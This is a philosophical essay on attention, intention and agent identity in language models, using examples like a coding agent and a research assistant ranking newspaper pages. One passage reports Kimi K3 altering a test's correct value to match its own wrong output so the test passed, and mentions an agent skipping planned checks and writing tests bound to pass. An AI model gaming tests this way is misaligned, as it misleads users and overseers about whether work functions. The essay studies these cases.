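Even if Claude needs an instruction before it looks for errors, it doesn't follow that the person who gave the instruction did the selecting. Cherry's instructions didn't make him the one who attended. Likewise, in the Invisible Gorilla experiment, which the blog post *paradigms of attention* describes, most viewers who were counting basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla suit. The instruction to count explains why they missed the gorilla, but the experimenter who gave it knew the gorilla was there.

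Prompts differ, though, in how much selecting they leave to the model. Suppose the chatroom app has a bug that lets people post under someone else's name.

The user might write, "Make sure nobody can impersonate another user." This gives the agent a goal, but the agent still has to work out which of the project's files and lines are relevant to it, much as a viewer counting passes has to follow the ball.

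Or the user might write, "Look at the line that sets the username." Here the user has done most of the selecting, but the agent still has to let that line, and not the hundreds around it, guide its next edit. Similarly, when a friend points out a heron on the riverbank, you still have to look at it yourself.

The user might also paste that one line into an empty conversation and ask for a better version. On Wu's account, the agent may still select among the line's properties and among possible replies. But the line guiding the answer is no evidence that the agent selected it, because the prompt contained nothing else to work on. The model is in the same position when a retrieval formula passes it a single memory.

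In Cuadron and Gupta's results, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their errors in one attempt when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. An agent told only that verification had failed must find the fault itself, so a repair in that case is better evidence of the agent's own selecting. Neither message was enough for most agents to fix most of their errors, so an agent still has a good deal to work out even when it knows which test failed.

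### Do models intend anything?

The viewers' counting was their own partly because they intended to count. So the comparison with a prompt holds only if the model also forms an intention, and the citrus experiment did not settle whether it does.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find the best evidence for intentions in coding agents. These agents break a large aim into smaller ones, often write an explicit plan, carry it out over many steps, and try something else when it fails. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein call interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these best explain its complex behaviour. An interpretationist can naturally say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's specification and intends to follow its plan.

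Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. The user sets the agent's goals, and each session starts fresh, so no stable set of beliefs builds up. Following the philosopher Raphaël Millière, they add that training may produce only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, so an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork with no clear order of priority. They consider instability the most serious problem, because slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave quite differently. They leave the question open, since it is possible to reply that each session produces a new agent with its own goals, or that the variety hides a stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

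Cappelen and Dever are much more confident in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that a thing can get aims from its history. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so. Training similarly preserves the network settings that score well and weakens those that score badly. Cappelen and Dever think it is anthropocentric to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can.

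If they are right, a model could have lasting aims that no prompt gave it, possibly including writing working code. Hicks looked for this sort of background interest and didn't find it. But the argument leaves open which aim the training favoured. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which Kimi K3's test contained the correct value for a physical stress. The model replaced this value with a calculation that matched its own wrong output, which was an efficient way to pass the test but made no sense as a way to get working code. The test then passed, but the code still failed three of five independent checks.

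According to Michael Bratman's influential planning theory, an intention settles what to do, leads the agent to work out the means, rules out incompatible options, and resists being reopened without good reason. Coding agents clearly work out means. The Claude that planned its checks and then skipped them did badly on settling what to do, although people also drop the last items on a list.

### Goals that come from someone else

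Suppose the agent does intend to prevent impersonation. The user gave it that goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein worry that this makes its desires "parasitic on explicit instructions". But people ordinarily take on goals from others. When you want soup and a waiter brings it, he intends to bring it, and he attends to the bowl to avoid spilling it.

The philosopher of action Alfred Mele describes a more extreme case. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and puts in long hours. Beth is just as gifted but has other priorities, until their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth then works as hard as Ann and is glad to. Mele denies that Beth is autonomous in working this way, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to assess and control her own values. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher of action, held that the origin of a desire doesn't matter if the person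 wholeheartedly identifies with it.

Frankfurt and Mele disagree about autonomy and responsibility, but neither needs to deny that Beth intends to finish her article or that she attends to her books. So even an implanted intention can make attention voluntary in Wu's sense, and it would be odd to say that the dean is attending to the books.

A prompt is more like a request than brainwashing. The model processes it as text along with everything else in its context, and models refuse some requests. Training is more like Beth's brainwashing, since it changes the model's tendencies directly. But Beth's brainwashers overrode settled values, which a network at the start of training doesn't have.

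The waiter has his own reason for taking on the goal, such as his wages or his pride in the job, but the model may lack one. A trained tendency to be helpful might serve as such a reason, in which case the model adopts the user's goal because of an aim it already had. Otherwise, the prompt may just trigger behaviour that looks like pursuing the goal.

Some critics say that a model's states have only "derived" meaning, borrowed from the people who wrote its training text. Cappelen and Dever reply that human thoughts borrow meaning too. Someone who thinks that quarks come in three colours can do so only because she learned the words from others, yet the thought is hers. This is a good reply about meaning, but it doesn't establish intention, which also requires commitment. An actor who says "I will kill the king" in a play means something by the words but doesn't intend to kill anyone.

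### Signs of a goal taken up

A goal that an agent has taken up should last. Researchers could tell a coding agent at the start of a project to make sure its work is reliable, remove that sentence from its context after a few tasks, and see whether it keeps checking its work. They would also have to remove any reminders in the scaffold, since those might be what keeps the agent checking. The goal need not outlive the project, just as Cherry's participants presumably stopped repeating what they heard when the experiment ended. It should also lapse once the reason for it is gone. An assistant that keeps mentioning the cello after its owner has collected it is following a habit rather than pursuing a goal.

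The goal should also carry over to situations where the usual methods don't work. An agent that has learned to run tests could be given a spreadsheet that has no tests. If it wants the result to be right, it might recalculate a few cells by another method, but if it has only learned that tests come at the end, it might do nothing or write a test that is bound to pass. Rewording the original instruction would also help show whether the agent has the goal, because a goal shouldn't disappear when the user says "dependable" instead of "reliable". Goldstein and Levinstein call for similar research on how far models' strategies in games survive changes to the prompt.

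Finally, the goal should survive distraction. GPT-5.2 met this standard much better than GPT-4o, since a distracting request hardly reduced its warnings. It would be unfair to demand perfection. Liu and Gabriel cite an estimate that about half of everyday human forgetting is failing to do something one meant to do. Someone who forgets to post a letter still intended to post it, and she shows this by being annoyed when she finds it in her bag and going back to the postbox. A coding agent could show the same kind of intention by stopping to run a check when it discovers, without a reminder, that it skipped one.

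## Model, character or whole system: which one would be attending?

A goal can last only as long as the thing that has it. With a person, there is little doubt what that thing is. But engineers can replace almost any part of a language agent while the rest keeps running, and then it is unclear whether it is still the same agent.

An AI research assistant might have three parts. A language model reads, reasons and writes. A separate search component, which is a much smaller network, ranks the pages of a newspaper archive by how well they match a query and passes on the best five. The scaffold connects the two and holds the instructions and a file of the model's notes. When the context window fills up, the scaffold has a second, cheaper model summarise the old text.

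A local historian asks the assistant why the town's ferry stopped running in 1931. The model writes the query "ferry closure 1931". The search component ranks a report about a new road bridge first and a ferryman's letter about unpaid wages sixth, which is too low for the letter to be passed to the model. The model answers that the bridge took the ferry's passengers.

Something in this system favoured the report over the letter. Whether the assistant did so depends on what the assistant is.

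### The candidates

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to abstract models or pieces of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the options he considers and adds two more.

The stored weights are the numbers that training produced. Thousands of conversations use them at once, and none changes them. Chalmers rejects the weights as a candidate partly for that reason, and partly because the same model behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires.

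An instance is the model running in one conversation. It can't be a particular machine, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. Philosophers therefore speak of a virtual instance, which continues when the computing moves to another machine. If a different model takes over partway through the conversation, a new instance begins, but Chalmers's thread continues.

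The character is the helpful assistant that the model presents. The whole system includes the model, the search component, the scaffold and the notes. The table shows how changing the model or the scaffold would affect each candidate.

| Candidate | Does it include the search component? | New model, old scaffold | Old model, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | No | A different one | The same one |
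| Instance | No | A different one | The same one, if the conversation carries over intact |
| Thread | No, though the pages it returns enter the thread | The same one | The same one, if the conversation carries over |
| Character | No | The same one only if the new model presents the same character | The same one, unless new instructions change it |
| Whole system | Yes | Arguably the same one with a new part | Arguably a different one |

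Only the whole system includes the search component. For the model or the character, the component is like the secretary who fetches a file for her manager, so neither of them is selecting when the component does the ranking.

Counting the component as part of the system isn't enough to make its ranking the system's own. By the standard drawn from the example of the woman's glass, the ranking would also have to respond to the system's aims and pick out what guides the system's answer. It responds to the historian's question only through a three-word query. It keeps the letter from guiding the answer, but the model chooses among the five pages that remain.

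### A new model in the old scaffold

Suppose the company that runs the assistant replaces the model overnight with one from another developer. The next morning, the historian sees the same name on the screen and asks whether the ferry had any other troubles. The new model reads the notes and yesterday's conversation, then carries on.

The historian would probably say that she is using the same assistant, and some researchers describe agents in a way that supports her. According to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), a language model agent typically consists of a prompt that describes the agent, other context and a request for action, all of which remain after the swap.

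Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take the agent to be a model plus the architecture around it. For their purposes, it wouldn't matter if the agent relied on several models, or on hand-written code for some of its abilities. They don't discuss replacing the model halfway through a task, but on their view, the assistant's stored beliefs and plans would survive the replacement.

Beckmann and Butlin think that a new mind would take over if a different model continued the conversation. A transformer stores the keys and values its attention heads compute for earlier tokens so that it can reuse them. A different model can't use these stored keys and values because its heads work differently, so it has to process the whole conversation afresh and form its own internal states.

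In their example, Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and steered the wording towards that ending. If another model took over after "His hunger", it might end the line with "habit" instead.

The research assistant could lose something similar. Perhaps the old model was about to look into the ferry company's debts but hadn't written this down. The new model would get the conversation without that inclination, and might search for accidents instead.

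This argument is strong for whatever the assistant hasn't written down. It is weaker if the notes include "check the company's debts next", because both models would then probably search for debts, and the aim would be the same after the swap. Engineers could give both models the same notes and compare their searches to see how much of the selecting depends on the model. That wouldn't settle whether the agent is the same. Beckmann and Butlin allow that an individual might survive such a change, since brain surgery could conceivably do something similar to a person.

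### The old model in a new scaffold

Meanwhile, the company uses the old model for a shoe shop. The new scaffold has different instructions, an empty notes file and a search component for customer records. The weights haven't changed, but nothing in the new system concerns the ferry, whereas an employee who changed jobs would remember her old one.

Beckmann and Butlin nevertheless take seriously the model-persona view, on which one mind could be at work in both places. On this view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour whenever it adopts a particular character. They compare this with the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer called Chanda becomes a digital copy of himself. It is natural to regard each copy as Chanda, even though his captors wipe his memory every day and run several copies at once. But the copies can be identified with Chanda because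 he had a life before he was copied, whereas the shoe shop's assistant and the historian's share no such past.

Wu's account gives another reason to doubt that such a mind could be what attends. On his view, a subject has to select because it can't do everything at once. A mind spread over thousands of conversations could search for ferries in one and shoes in another at the same time. Taking one step excludes another only within a single conversation. So if anything here faces the Many-Many Problem, it's probably something that belongs to one conversation.

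The case becomes harder if the company also copies the historian's conversation to the old model in its new scaffold. Both models then have the conversation, but only the new model has the notes and the archive. Both can answer her next question, and they may disagree. They can't both be the one assistant she used yesterday. To choose between them, we would have to decide whether the internal states that the old model can rebuild matter more than the notes and the job.

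### What holds a conversation together

Even if nobody swaps any parts, a conversation may not contain a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin discuss an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that a model computes each token in a separate pass through the network. He thinks that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one pass with the next, which is too little to unite the passes into one mind. On his view, the lasting partner in the conversation is an illusion. If so, nothing in the research assistant lasts long enough to keep attending to the bridge report while the assistant writes a paragraph about it.

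They reply that stored keys and values connect the passes much more richly than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, they count 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers, to the previous hundred tokens. The plan to end a line on "rabbit" can influence every word leading up to it through these connections.

They also tested whether the stored states matter when the text stays the same. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which an AI had come to describe itself as conscious, then altered the stored keys and values for the AI's own words. When they asked the model who it was, its answers described it as a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the edit, and as a language model ten times out of ten with it. The experiment was small and used only one model, but it is direct evidence that more than the transcript connects one reply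 with the next.

Moving a conversation to another server largely preserves these connections, because the new server usually runs the same model over the same text and so rebuilds almost exactly the same states.

The research assistant's scaffold is more disruptive. When it replaces old text with a summary, the model must recompute its states from different words, and the new states may lack whatever the summary left out. Beckmann and Butlin don't discuss this case, but by their reasoning it falls between a change of server and a change of model. A subject that consists in these connections might last only from one summary to the next. Chalmers's thread would survive more easily, because it requires only that each instance take over the context of the conversation. So the scaffold may affect how long the subject lasts, even if the subject is entirely inside the model.

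### Is the character there while the model reads?

A character has something like values, so it is a natural candidate to have the goals that shape a selection. There is also some evidence that characters correspond to identifiable states of the network. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from librarian to ghost, and averaged the internal activity for each role. In one model, four directions in this activity accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. In all three, the main direction ran from roles close to the trained assistant to roles far from it.

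This research suggests another way to divide up minds, which Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view. On this view, a mind is the part of an instance in which one character is active. If a user gradually draws the model from the helpful assistant to a character that claims to be conscious, the conversation contains two minds, one after the other.

The usual objection is that people survive changes of character. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his head, but he was still Gage and kept his memories. The model's second character likewise has access to the states the first one left behind. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this is a real problem for the view, which implies that a mind can begin already connected to someone else's.

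Another of their small experiments raises a further difficulty about attention. They forced Qwen's internal state to stay close to the assistant's while it wrote its replies, but not while it read the user's messages. This kept the replies in character but made almost no difference to the state during reading. They suggest that, while reading, the model uses the same direction to represent the user. Search results are also text that the model reads, so if it treats them in the same way, the helpful character may not be active when the model picks out the sentence about the bridge.

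The J-space experiments suggest the opposite, since they found signs of the Assistant's point of view while a model was still reading a user's message. The findings may be compatible, because they concern different models and measurements.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that the character persists during reading because the model is poised to return to it. That may be enough for the character to exist, but for it to attend, its priorities would also have to affect what the model takes from the text. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same newspaper page after putting it into different characters, restoring the original character before it answers, and checking whether its answers use different facts.

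### Otto's notebook

The search component counts as part of the agent only if the agent extends beyond the model. The best-known argument that a mind can extend beyond its usual boundary is in Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998).

Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, he believed it before he opened the notebook.

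Clark and Chalmers count information a person could look up as a belief only under certain conditions. Otto relies on his notebook constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote each fact down because he accepted it at the time, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition was necessary.

The assistant's notes meet these conditions fairly well, provided the scaffold includes the notes in every prompt. The model wrote them and usually treats them as true. The newspaper archive meets the conditions much less well, because the model has never seen most of it and a good research assistant would check a newspaper report before believing it.

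One can extend the argument to the search component, even though it doesn't store information. Suppose Otto's notebook had a mechanism that opened it at the page closest to what he wanted. The mechanism would do for him what unconscious recall does for Inga, and we count her recall as her own. So a component that searched the assistant's notes would more plausibly be part of the assistant than one that searches the archive, which works more like a library catalogue.

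Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a mind with being part of it. A mathematician's pencil and her calculation affect each other, but the pencil isn't thinking. They also argued that mental states must have a meaning of their own, whereas the marks in Otto's notebook get their meaning only from how people use them.

The point about coupling is much like the distinction between constituting and enabling in the glass case. It is a good reason not to infer that the search component is part of the assistant merely because the answer depends on it. The requirement about meaning is harder to apply here. It would exclude the notes, but it might also exclude the model, if the model's states have only the borrowed meaning that some critics attribute to them.

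Both sides agree that Otto has a mind but disagree about how far it extends. There is no such agreement that the research assistant has a mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini avoid this problem because, on their view, the agent exists only at the level of the whole system, and the model does its information processing. They don't start with a model that has a mind and then add tools to it.

The objection about coupling therefore has less force against them, but they still need a reason to include some things and not others. The historian's questions also determine what the assistant does, and nobody thinks she is part of the assistant. Pointing to the search component's regular role in forming the assistant's beliefs would not be enough, because the archive has such a role too, and so would a newspaper editor who answered the model's queries by email.

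### Does the letter reach the agent?

The philosopher Neil Levy suggests another way to draw the boundary. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he argues that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are conscious of certain facts about it. His reason is that only a conscious representation can interact with all of the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and so on, or "the full range of the agent's personal-level propositional attitudes" (quoted in Caruso, *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, 2015). Levy thinks that behaviour driven by unconscious representations is inflexible and stereotyped.

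We can apply this idea without deciding whether the assistant is conscious, by asking whether information reaches the systems that together make up the agent. The bridge report reaches them. Once it is in the context window, the model can compare it with the notes, treat it as unreliable, or use it to plan another search. The search component scores the letter, but the score affects only the letter's place in a list. By this test, the assistant was able to assess the report, but no system that makes up the assistant compared the report with the letter.

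In *Agency is realized by subpersonal mechanisms too*, Levy (2018) responds to John Doris, who argues that our agency fails when our behaviour results from processes we wouldn't endorse. Levy replies that what matters is whether we *should* endorse them. If subpersonal mechanisms enable us to respond to reasons, he argues, they help to make up our agency instead of defeating it.

On that standard, the ranking could be part of the assistant's agency even though the model never sees how it works. But the ranking would have to track reasons, and it tracks similarity to a query. Similar pages often do contain relevant reasons, because a page about a ferry's closure is likely to contain evidence about why it closed. The letter has little similarity to the query, but the unpaid wages it mentions might mean that the company was failing before the bridge opened, which would be a good reason to doubt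 the assistant's answer. If engineers trained the search component to find pages that would change the model's conclusions, there would be a stronger case for counting its rankings as the assistant's own.

### Agents that sustain themselves

Some philosophers think no combination of these parts could be an agent in the full sense. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) draws on theories that tie the mind to a living or acting body and sets three conditions for autonomous agency.

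1. Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its environment.
2. Normativity: its own continued existence sets standards, so that things can go well or badly for it.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system regulates its dealings with the environment according to those standards, and is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to keep going, and it changes its own movement to reach the sugar. A nurse's care may be just as good for a patient, but the patient isn't acting, because the care comes from the nurse.

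Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and largely fails the third, because people build and maintain it, its goals come from a training procedure outside it, and it waits for prompts. They also find it hard to say whether the system would be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever the text is about.

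The research assistant comes a little closer to meeting the conditions than a bare model does. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a scaffold helps with the third condition, because the model can write text that changes what it does next. The notes may also help with the first, since they let the assistant's past activity shape its later behaviour. Still, the assistant doesn't repair its servers, and nothing goes badly for it if the historian gets a wrong answer.

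They say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This part of their case is now dated, because coding agents run their own tests on nearly every task. They could reply that the agents do this because training rewarded it, so the standard still comes from outside.

It isn't obvious that attending requires all this. Jennings would be sympathetic to these conditions, since she also requires a body, but Wu's account doesn't require one. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models easily count as agents on theories that define the mind by how it processes representations. Their conditions therefore give only those who already think that minds depend on life, or something like it, a reason to deny that the assistant attends.

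Millière and Buckner describe a much less demanding account, which Butlin proposed in 2025. On this account, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Many language agents arguably qualify. But in the research assistant, most of that learning happened when the developer trained the model, before anyone built the scaffold or connected it to the archive. So the model is a better candidate for the agent than the whole system is, unless the notes also let the assistant learn from its searches.

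### Is the boundary a matter of convention?

Perhaps the right boundary depends on one's purpose. An engineer who wants to know why the answer omitted the letter will treat the search component as a separate thing that failed. The historian, who must decide whether to trust the answer, cares about everything that shaped it. A court might need an entity that it can still hold responsible next year, and someone concerned about the welfare of AI might look for whichever candidate has coherent preferences. Beckmann and Butlin think there may be no single solution that suits all such purposes. They cite Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), who argue that we can count language models at different levels in different contexts.

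*Beyond persons* applies a similar idea to the personal/subpersonal distinction, and extends it to animals and artificial agents. Some explanations concern an agent's interaction with its environment, and others concern the physical or computational conditions that make the interaction possible. If the agent is the whole system, the historian is part of its environment and the search component is part of its machinery. If the agent is the model, the search component is part of its environment, because the model sends it queries and gets pages back. So the same ranking can be a subpersonal process in one explanation and an external event in another.

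In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert doubts that even people have a personal level. He argues that it disappears from view once we look at the mind as cognitive scientists do. If he is right, the assistant's unclear boundary doesn't set it apart from the woman reaching for her glass, because there is no level at which her grip size could be *her* selection either.

Convention settles what "the assistant" refers to, but it doesn't by itself make "the assistant attends" true or false. Geographers can choose which of two streams counts as the source of a river, but they can't then choose how long the river is. Similarly, once we have said whether we mean the model or the whole system, whether its goals affect the ranking and whether the ranking affects the answer are matters of fact. Engineers can test for these effects by changing the goals or the ranking and seeing what else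 changes. Drawing the boundary differently doesn't resolve the separate dispute about what attention requires.

Where we draw the assistant's boundary can still affect what we should say. Suppose the historian finds the letter herself and complains that the assistant ignored it. If the assistant is the model, her complaint is wrong, because the model never had the letter and so couldn't ignore it. If the assistant is the whole system, her complaint has more merit, because the system could have used the letter but selected the report instead. The two answers don't conflict, because one is about the model and the other is about the whole system.

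Barandiaran and Almendros deny that social convention could settle what language models are. Their example of a bacterium helps explain the appeal of this position, since a bacterium has a membrane regardless of what interests biologists. Engineers or users drew all of the research assistant's boundaries, so one could infer that none of these boundaries encloses a subject.

That inference is too quick, because a boundary people drew can still mark a real difference in how the parts work together. Suppose the engineers rebuilt the assistant so that the search component used the notes to rank pages, and the summariser kept whatever the next searches would need. A change in the historian's question would then alter what every part selected, and we would have a reason, independent of anyone's interests, to treat the whole system as one agent. In the present version, the search component would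 rank the letter sixth for anyone who typed the same three words.
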